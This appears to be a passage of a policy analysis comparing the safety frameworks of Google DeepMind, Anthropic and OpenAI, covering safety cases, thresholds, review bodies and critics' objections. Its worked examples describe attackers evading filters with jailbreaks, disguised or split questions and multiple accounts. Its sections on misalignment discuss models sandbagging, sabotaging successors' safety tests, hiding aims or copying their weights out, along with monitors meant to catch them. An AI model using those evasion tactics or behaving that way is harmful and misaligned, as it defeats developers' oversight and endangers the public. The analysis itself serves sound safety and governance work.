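| Approval before external release | Required | Required |
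| Resubmission of material updates | No rule | Required for the safety case |

Security Level 2+ builds on the second security level defined by the research organisation RAND, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Suppose Model A has a filter that blocks nine out of ten disguised requests for help with a weapon, and Google DeepMind closes an account after three blocked requests. The company reports this information in the residual risk assessment. The reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable, and the company releases the model.

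Model B has the same filter and the same rule about accounts, but the company must now also argue that they are enough. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five difficult questions. He gets one answer for every nine blocked requests on average, and each account allows him three blocked requests, so he uses up about three accounts per answer and 15 for all five. The argument works only if identity checks stop one person from opening 15 accounts. The safety case therefore needs evidence about the identity checks, and the filter's test results alone would not have shown this.

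In reality, it is hard to decide which of the two models one has. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out that the framework does not explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm in practice. That distinction determines whether the company has to write a safety case. In its earlier report on the model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data.

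The company's public findings may also leave unclear whether a model needs a safety case. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company wrote in October 2026 that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was "approaching" the CBRN CCL without protections. The framework requires a safety case for a model that has reached a CCL, but it does not explain what to do when the company cannot rule out that a model is close to one.

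### Who reviews the safety case

Google DeepMind has revised the wording on review in each new version of its framework, but the latest version still does not make clear who approves a safety case.

| Version | When a safety case is due | What may not go ahead without approval | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | At deployment level 2, which no CCL was tied to | No approval procedure for the safety case | Not named |
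| 2.0 | At a misuse CCL, including ML R&D | General availability | "Appropriate corporate governance body" |
| 3.0 | At a misuse or ML R&D CCL | External deployment and, for ML R&D, large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1 | At a misuse or ML R&D CCL | External deployment and, for ML R&D, high-risk internal deployment | "Appropriate governance function" |

Only version 2.0 of the framework names review bodies. It gives three examples of councils that would review and approve the response plan after a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was carrying out the framework. One of the three councils probably reviewed safety cases as well, but the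 company did not specify this.

Google DeepMind dropped the names in version 3.0 and changed "body" to "function", which could mean a committee, a department or a single executive. Version 3.1 added a short, one-paragraph section on governance. It describes an internal structure with clearly allocated responsibilities, procedures for escalating problems, and legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it names no council, office or person. Anthropic and OpenAI both name who reviews and who decides.

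*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI author, describes version 3.1 as an improvement overall. It says the TCLs make the company act on risks before they become severe, and it also welcomes the higher security standard and the clearer description of the process. But it calls the governance section thin because the section doesn't specify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

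The same author criticises the lack of outside accountability. Google DeepMind involves external experts "as needed", but doesn't explain when that is, what they would do or what they would see. None of the four versions requires Google DeepMind to publish a safety case or have outsiders review it. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments, possibly including test results and plans for protections.

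The author also suggested that Google DeepMind report on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic does. The company has since moved in that direction. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external safety testing. The company also added broad assessments of the risk of losing control of its models and of how far they automate its own research. It said that faster progress called for more "transparency and accountability to the public", in a passage quoted by thezvi. Outside testers can provide evidence for a safety case, but testing gives them no say in whether the company accepts the argument.

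In 2026, Google planned to move 90 specialists who assess its models' risks, including CBRN risks, out of Google DeepMind by early September. They would join Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy department, according to a Russian news report based on Quartz's reporting, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Several team members feared that the move could limit their independence and their access to the people who build the models. Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, replied that its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind. Google said that bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products.

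King's assurances concern the specialists who assess the risks and leave open who accepts those risks on the company's behalf. Version 3.1 does not specify where in Google the "governance function" sits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the move brought the specialists closer to whoever accepts the risks or further from them.

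## Anthropic from October 2024 to May 2025: two reports and an affirmative case

Anthropic introduced two written arguments, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version took effect on 15 October 2024, nearly four months before Google DeepMind made safety cases a condition of general release. Anthropic kept both reports in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025).

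Anthropic had drawn on safety case methods but did not call either report a safety case. Instead, it used the term "affirmative case" for three different arguments. It had to argue in a Capability Report that a model was still far enough below a dangerous threshold, and in a Safeguards Report that Anthropic had met the required standard of protection. It also expected to need an affirmative case about models that pursue misaligned goals, but only once a model could automate AI research to a certain extent.

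### Arguments instead of fixed tests

Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of a set of autonomy tasks had reached the threshold. In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve each one beforehand. Staff could now choose the tests for each model, but they had to use the results to argue that the model was far enough from the threshold.

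Version 2.0 had two thresholds. A model that could significantly help novices with CBRN weapons needed ASL-3 protections for both security and deployment. A model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research needed at least ASL-3 security. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks but promised to keep assessing the risk.

The old autonomy test became a "checkpoint". Anthropic no longer required ASL-3 protections once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Instead, it would start testing the model against the AI research threshold, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by that point. A commenter on Anthropic's announcement objected that the company had replaced the old trigger with a much more dangerous one without explaining why. The changelog does give a thin reason, which is that Anthropic now believed the original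 abilities did not call for ASL-3.

The same reader complained that the decision now depended on the personal judgement of two executives. Another reader pointed out that version 1.0 had not fully specified its tests either. The critic then withdrew part of the complaint, but maintained that version 1.0 had at least tried to tie Anthropic's response to test results, while version 2.0 openly relied on judgement.

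*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post from the time, was more forgiving. It said the new requirements for protections amounted to a promise to "make a safety case", and accepted this because it is hard to know in advance which protections will work. But it also said that another company could no longer make itself safe just by adopting the text, because so much depended on who judged the arguments. It therefore called for strong outside auditing.

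### The Capability Report

Anthropic first ran a preliminary check to see whether a model needed a full assessment. The model needed one if its effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time. Anthropic promised to run these checks "routinely", which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised as a loophole. If Anthropic checked after five and a half months and then again two months later, more than six months would pass without a full assessment.

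The report had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold unless improvements made after its main training were surprisingly large. Anthropic counted improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. It allowed for these because customers can fine-tune some models and a thief could keep improving a stolen one, but it admitted that such effects are very hard to estimate. The argument had to meet four criteria.

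For threat models, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most harmful ways someone could misuse the ability, including who the attackers were, what route they would take and which step they could not manage without the model. It also had to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat that carried substantial risk. That is difficult, because listing the known threats does not prove that there are no others.

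To meet the criterion for evaluations, Anthropic needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a fault in the test, such as software that cut off long answers. It also had to explain why the tests gave the results they did. The critic who commented on the announcement doubted that anyone could give such an explanation, since researchers mostly cannot yet explain why a model behaves as it does.

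For elicitation, Anthropic had to show that its researchers, given the resources of a realistic attacker, could not get seriously useful results from the model. It had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get past its safeguards, so it tested versions without safety training. At a minimum, it fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

This criterion addressed the elicitation gaps of Anthropic's first year. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed the company's claim that it had probably not underestimated its models by much. An Anthropic employee replied that the company had underestimated them significantly, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the outcome. This defence is reasonable for weak models, but less so as models approach a threshold.

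Under the last criterion, forecasting, Anthropic had to estimate informally how likely more training or better elicitation was to raise the scores before the next full assessment. These forecasts replaced the sixfold safety buffer of version 1.0. If a model was just below a threshold, the RSO could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

If Anthropic could not make this argument, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts rate weapon plans written by novices with access to a model 25% better than plans written by novices without it. The trial is small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, and Anthropic considers 50% dangerous. The most likely figure is well below 50%, but Anthropic cannot rule out that the true one is above it, so it must apply ASL-3 protections and then assess whether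 the model needs stronger ones.

Anthropic expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule that out. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without being sure that the model needed them.

### The Safeguards Report

A model that needed ASL-3 protections also needed a Safeguards Report for each required standard. The policy listed seven criteria for the deployment standard, which concerned misuse by people with access to the model, and four for the security standard, which concerned theft of the weights.

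| Standard | Criterion | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped how attackers could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Deployment | Defence in depth | Build several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses |
| Deployment | Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently |
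| Deployment | Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and fix breaches quickly enough |
| Deployment | Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly |
| Deployment | Trusted users | Set rules for giving some users a less restricted version, and show that other controls are equally reliable |
| Deployment | Third-party environments | Document how models on a partner's systems meet the same criteria |
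| Security | Threat modelling | Work out which attackers might steal the weights, and how |
| Security | Security frameworks | Follow industry standards on access, software supply chains, monitoring and staffing |
| Security | Audits | Plan independent checks of the security programme and report the findings to management |
| Security | Third-party environments | Document how models on a partner's systems meet the same criteria |

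Few of these criteria included a number. One exception was staffing, where Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related areas. It had already reported about 8% in May 2024, according to a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

The rapid remediation criterion shows what an argument in a Safeguards Report might look like. Suppose a novice needs 42 days of help from an unrestricted model to make a weapon. After 21 days he finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and Anthropic blocks it 7 days later. If this repeats, each round takes 28 days and gives him 7 days of help, so he has all the help he needs after six rounds, or 168 days. When Anthropic assesses whether a model has reached the CBRN threshold, it assumes that attackers have up to a year, and by that measure the safeguards have failed.

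If Anthropic can block each jailbreak within 2 days, the novice needs 21 rounds of 23 days each, or 483 days in total, so he runs out of time. Anthropic would need evidence for the 21 days, such as red-team results, and for the 2 days, such as records of past responses. It would also have to show that its monitors detect almost every jailbreak, because a single missed jailbreak could give him all 42 days of help.

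Because the criteria depend on each other, Anthropic did not set a pass mark for red-teaming. Version 1.0 had set a rough number of hours for expert attacks, but the standard now depended partly on how well Anthropic monitored its models and how quickly it could respond. Anthropic added that it might be unable to meet the standard if it published a model's weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without supervision.

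Critics disagreed about whether this was a step backwards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* at first called the new security standard too vague. A commenter replied that it was clearer than the old one about which attackers Anthropic had to withstand and how it had to check its work. The author later agreed that a promise to use particular measures could waste resources on the wrong ones.

### When the protections were not ready

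If Anthropic could not show that its protections met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further training. The chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker or simpler to set up. For example, Anthropic could switch to a weaker model for questions on a dangerous topic, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures were not good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which standard it had failed. It expected this would rarely be necessary.

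Anthropic also promised not to train a model at least as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place, but it could continue training without the deployment protections. A reader of Anthropic's announcement noticed that the policy set no time limit on interim measures. If a standard proved impossible to meet, Anthropic could apparently keep a model in use under those measures indefinitely.

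Version 2.0 also allowed Anthropic to lower the standard itself if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could do so on the grounds that it would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. In version 1.0, Anthropic had reserved such loosening for an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and had promised to consult governments first.

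### The affirmative case on misaligned goals

Both reports dealt mainly with what people might do with a model, while the remaining affirmative case concerned what a model might do on its own. Version 2.0 covered it in a single sentence, in the entry for AI research and development (AI R&D). Once a model reached the AI R&D threshold, Anthropic expected to need "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". Anthropic promised to be more precise when a model reached the checkpoint for software tasks.

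*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised version 2.0 for containing almost nothing about models that copy their own weights out of the company or hide their aims. Version 1.0 had used the term "containment", which covered escape by the model as well as theft, while version 2.0 referred only to security. An affirmative case would presumably have had to address such behaviour, but the policy did not describe what the case should contain.

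In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic turned the expectation into a commitment. The affirmative case would identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would describe, "as relevant", evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, the protections in place, and Anthropic's overall reasoning. Version 2.2 used the same wording.

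For example, suppose a model writes the safety tests for its successor. One immediate risk is that it deliberately makes them too easy. Anthropic would need evidence on whether the model could do this unnoticed, and on whether it had ever shown a tendency to do such things. Anthropic would also describe how staff and automated monitors check the tests and how many planted errors they catch. Finally, it would have to explain why, given all this, the remaining risk is acceptable. If these checks catch only clumsy errors, the argument has to rely on evidence that the model cannot make subtle ones or is not inclined to.

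The new text was more useful than the old sentence, but it omitted the words "strong" and "accountability". Anthropic had not explained "accountability", which may have meant that a named person would answer for the argument and for carrying out the measures it relied on. Anthropic did not specify an acceptable level of risk in either version.

Anthropic also split the AI R&D threshold in two. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write the affirmative case and have ASL-3 security. AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-backed thieves, and Anthropic expected it to require an affirmative case too. In version 2.0, Anthropic had expected the combined threshold to need security against states, especially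 if progress accelerated dramatically. After the split, it no longer mentioned that expectation for the lower level.

The higher level, AI R&D-5, had a numerical definition, unlike the lower one. A model reached it if it could cause effective compute to grow 1,000-fold in a single year. Anthropic based this threshold on its estimate that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, the product of 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after the main training. Two years of growth at that rate gives 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

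*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that this would take more than doubling the speed of research. If computing power still grows 4.2-fold a year, the other two factors must together contribute about 290-fold growth instead of the usual 8.4-fold, so progress from them would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before. Effective compute is also hard to measure, because researchers have to infer it from test scores.

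Version 2.1 also added a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 protections but had not yet written the details. It dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped into levels. It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger protections.

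Anthropic's policy did not make clear who would approve the affirmative case on misalignment. It listed the case among the required safeguards, so the case might have gone through the same procedure as a Safeguards Report. But the criteria for that report covered only the ASL-3 standards, and Anthropic promised to publish summaries of the two reports without mentioning the case. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold and published a sabotage risk report on the model. It replaced the whole scheme later that month.

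### Who could block a release

Both reports went through the same procedure. Staff wrote each report, with a recommendation on deployment, and sent it to the chief executive and the RSO. They decided whether the argument was good enough and whether to release the model. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company proceeded.

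| Person or group | Role in versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Power to block a release under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decided together with the RSO | Yes |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Decided together with the chief executive | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Board of directors | Received the decision, report and feedback in advance | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Received the same documents in advance | No |
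| Staff | Gave feedback and could report breaches anonymously | No |
| Outside experts | Gave advice and feedback | No |
| US government | Received notice if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection | No |

The policy had no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO, but the RSO's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, which suggests that a refusal would have stopped a release. The board could have used its ordinary powers over the chief executive, but the policy did not give it a vote on individual models. The board had to approve changes to the policy, so when Anthropic moved the tests out of the policy, it also moved the choice of tests from the board to management.

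Readers of Anthropic's announcement argued about how much power this gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The critic noted that he had a strong incentive to release models, because holding them back could endanger the company. Another reader replied that Amodei could only approve or reject the responsible team's argument, not declare a model safe himself, so in effect he had only an additional veto. This is right if the team is free to conclude that a model is dangerous. But the team worked for Amodei, and the policy gave him and the RSO the "ultimate determination".

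The RSO was not independent of management either. When version 2.0 took effect, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. Both men therefore had senior roles in building the models they had to approve for release.

Internal teams gave feedback on every report, mainly to improve future assessments. For "high-stakes issues", the chief executive and the RSO would "likely" ask for internal and outside feedback before deciding. Anthropic shared summaries of the reports with ordinary staff and a nearly complete version with a smaller group. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the RSO, and the policy required a way to take complaints about the RSO's own conduct to the board.

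Anthropic had to reconsider and re-approve its ASL-3 protections at least once a year. It also promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures. The reviewer would examine the process, not the outcome, and so could confirm that the right people had received a Capability Report without judging whether its argument was sound.

A drafting error in version 2.0 shows how little the board's role depended on the details of the argument. The text required management to send the Capability Report to the board and the trust after a decision on safeguards, but Anthropic clearly meant the Safeguards Report and corrected the error in version 2.1.

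### The change on insiders

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2. Eight days later, it announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections.

Until then, the standard had covered theft by employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a foreign state was involved. Anthropic defined these as people who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees with neither kind of access.

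The new definition is in some tension with Anthropic's security plans. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans to end persistent high-level access to the weights and grant temporary access only with another employee's approval. Under version 2.2, an employee who could request such temporary access counted as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic no longer had to show that its security would stop that employee, though it might still guard against them.

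Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, since Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. He doubted that the company could protect itself against organised criminals, as the standard still required, if the exclusion covered much of its technical staff. Criminals often break into an employee's account and use that person's access.

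Anthropic called the change minor and defended it in the changelog. For CBRN-3, the weapons threshold that required ASL-3 protections, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting unrestricted help. It argued that a jailbreak that works on almost any question was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic was mainly worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

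Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, though he warned that a model stolen for other reasons could still spread widely. He rejected the argument about AI research because a model that can do a junior researcher's job could greatly speed up the work of a less careful developer who got hold of it. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, and some of those models could be far more capable than Claude Opus 4.

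If theft is a minor concern at AI R&D-4, as Anthropic's argument about AI research suggests, its policy's requirement for ASL-3 security does little to address the main danger there. Safety would then depend mostly on the affirmative case about misalignment, for which the policy had no detailed criteria.

The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. He did not claim to know this, and he described ways the company could have complied, such as using temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. He also thought that a short period of weaker security for this model was not very serious, and that other companies mostly had worse policies. His main complaint was that outsiders had to trust Anthropic. They could read the new footnote and the reasons for it, but they could not check whether the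 company's security had met the old standard.

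## OpenAI in April 2025: Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI dropped its scorecard on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic introduced its two reports. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also writes two reports, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. OpenAI notes in a footnote that these parallel Anthropic's updated policy.

OpenAI's reports match Anthropic's less closely than their names suggest. Anthropic had to argue in its Capability Report that a model was far enough from a threshold, whereas OpenAI mainly compiles test results in its Capabilities Report. OpenAI makes most of its argument in the Safeguards Report, which is much like a safety case, although version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not use that term. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

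### Which risks and models need the reports

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds in three "Tracked Categories" (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). To be tracked, a risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also not have been possible with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI placed nuclear weapons and several forms of autonomy in "Research Categories", which it studies without setting these thresholds.

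Persuasion is on neither list. The model in OpenAI's 2023 example, which went from "high" to "medium" for persuasion, would need no report on that ability under version 2. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its ban on political campaigning and on investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. They also cited an unnamed safety researcher who found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Thezvi attacked the last criterion, arguing that harm from a very persuasive model might be impossible to undo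 because the people who could stop it would have been persuaded not to. This objection is strongest for the beta's "critical" level, a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

Within the three categories, the framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses its risks. This includes every frontier model meant for external release and any internal-only agent that substantially advances the frontier. An existing model can need new reports if, for example, OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

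OpenAI does not define "frontier model". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing safety evaluations. That same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

### The Capabilities Report

OpenAI puts every covered model through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that it can repeat often. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the scores, with any observations that affect how to read them, into the Capabilities Report and send it to SAG. SAG can find that the model has or has not reached High or Critical, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

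Suppose a test has 300 questions about problems in a biology laboratory and an indicative threshold of 180 correct answers. A model that gets 195 right has passed the threshold, but SAG still has to weigh all the evidence and will usually investigate further. It might order a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model, and conclude that the model is below High if they do no better with it. If the model gets 150 right, SAG may conclude that it is below High and recommend nothing further.

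OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It tries to raise that bound by testing with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Even so, if a better prompt found two months later adds 30 correct answers, a model that scored 150 would score 180. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but it doesn't set a safety margin or require a forecast like the one in Anthropic's Capability Report.

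OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company automated testing because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests had to keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also cites reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Thezvi accepted that automated tests were unavoidable, but thought it very unwise to rely on them alone for a model near a threshold. If a model scores low on purpose, which is called sandbagging, OpenAI proposes to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

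Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the beta, the Preparedness team had tested some versions trained for misuse. Version 2 mentions such training as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. The change is sensible if nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the model, but someone who stole the weights could. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

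### Why OpenAI stopped rerunning the tests

In the change log of version 2, OpenAI calls the beta's practice of rerunning capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" and says it will assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. OpenAI does not explain the flaw, but the biology test shows how the approach can fail.

The model that answered 195 of the 300 questions is now trained to refuse dangerous requests. When OpenAI repeats the test, the model answers 6 questions correctly. As in the persuasion example, the model still has the ability but refuses to use it. The questions are worded plainly because they were written to measure knowledge of biology, not to trick the model into answering. An attacker would present them as homework, split them into harmless-looking parts or add a jailbreak from the internet, and might get most of the answers back. OpenAI could lower the score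 further by training the model to refuse questions that resemble the test, but this would do little to stop the attacker.

The second score also leaves out protections such as limiting access to trusted users. When several protections are in place, one combined score cannot show which one is responsible for the result, or what would happen if that protection failed.

### The Safeguards Report

For version 2, OpenAI starts from the harm. Staff list the plausible ways in which it could come about in the planned deployment, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure whether every safeguard works and what result would be good enough. They then write a Safeguards Report, which should contain:

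- the ways severe harm could occur, each matched to the safeguards and security controls against it
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limits of the information.

SAG uses both reports to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse those it built and tested for earlier deployments.

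OpenAI said the new framework had stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means, but it did not attach a level of risk or confidence to the phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the new version, approved of the kinds of protection against misuse but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also said that nobody could judge the level of security from the general principles OpenAI had listed. OpenAI's defence is that it will tailor safeguards to each risk and that many of the techniques still need research, so its examples are only illustrations. That is a fair reason not to prescribe particular filters, but a weaker one for not saying how reliable they have to be.

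### From claims to tests

The illustrations are in an appendix, where OpenAI lists claims it could make about a model at the High level, safeguards that would support each claim, and ways to test them. It treats harm by malicious users separately from harm by a misaligned model.

| Source of harm | Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model | Measure the resources red-teamers need to succeed |
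| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | Monitors stop misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable | Check how much misuse the monitors detect |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access | People with access will not use the model for severe harm | Widen access gradually and watch for abuse |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model cannot carry out the harm alone | Give it long tasks without human direction |
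| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations | Build situations that probe for deception |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions that rule out the harm | Observe it in large-scale, realistic use |
| Misaligned model | System oversight | People and AI monitors catch harmful actions | Have red-teamers train a hostile agent |
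| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | See whether it can break weaker versions of the security controls |

OpenAI must show that one or more of these claims addresses every plausible known route to severe harm. The railway engineers argued for their level crossing in a similar way.

A model that is High in biology illustrates the Robustness claim. OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release. One route to harm is a novice using jailbreaks to get help with all five. To prevent this, OpenAI trains the model to refuse and to withstand known jailbreaks, and filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data. It then measures the resources an attacker needs to succeed, which it calls "success per resources".

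Suppose 20 experts spend 50 hours each attacking the model. In these 1,000 hours they find four jailbreaks, or one every 250 hours, and each jailbreak works for only one stage. A novice as good at finding jailbreaks as the experts would need 1,250 hours, or 31 weeks of full-time work, to find the five required. If OpenAI had decided beforehand that 1,000 hours was enough, the safeguards would pass.

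The result depends on no jailbreak working for more than one stage. If one jailbreak works for all five, the novice needs 250 hours, and if somebody posts it online, he needs a few minutes. OpenAI therefore also proposes to count the jailbreaks found in earlier deployments and to pay the public for finding new ones. If those checks turn up a jailbreak that works for everything, Robustness is no longer enough on its own, and OpenAI also needs the monitoring claim, with evidence on how fast it fixes a known jailbreak and how easily a user can open undetected accounts.

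The framework's closest phrase to "safety case" is "Safeguards case", which appears only once, in the table of Research Categories, and is not defined. If a model at High or Critical is found to be able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the Safeguards case must be robust to that. The phrase presumably means the reasoning in the Safeguards Report, but the four required items do not oblige anyone to write that reasoning out. Staff could match each route to a filter, attach the test results, estimate the residual risk and leave the reader to work out how the filters and results support the estimate. OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" as an aspiration in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

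Thezvi's more basic objection was that listing plausible dangers and answering them one by one fails against a system that can think of things its developers cannot. Anthropic's Safeguards Report had the same weakness, but Anthropic at least had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways attackers could cause a catastrophe, whereas OpenAI has to address only the plausible routes it knows about.

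### The "misalignment" safeguards report

OpenAI also provides for a separate "misalignment" safeguards report, about harm that a model might cause on its own. This is easy to miss because it appears in the table of Research Categories, beside long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. The entry requires the report if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, which is much more than the main table of thresholds requires.

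| Threshold | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| High, cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| High, self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

A model reaches High for self-improvement when, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Thezvi found it odd that OpenAI required only better security for such a model. Thezvi also found it odd that OpenAI required misalignment safeguards in only one category after writing that several categories posed a misalignment risk.

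The entry on long-range autonomy partly answers him, but it may apply either to every model at High or only to those that are also capable of long-range autonomy. A High biology model that cannot work for long on its own would need the report only on the first reading. The difference matters little for that model, since its report could rest on its lack of autonomy. A High self-improvement model that can work alone needs the report on either reading. It is unclear how firm the duty is, because the column is headed "Potential response".

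*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new version's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, a subject the beta version had covered in one "extremely frustrating" sentence. But it called the new framework "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment, and some of the proposed safeguards worrying.

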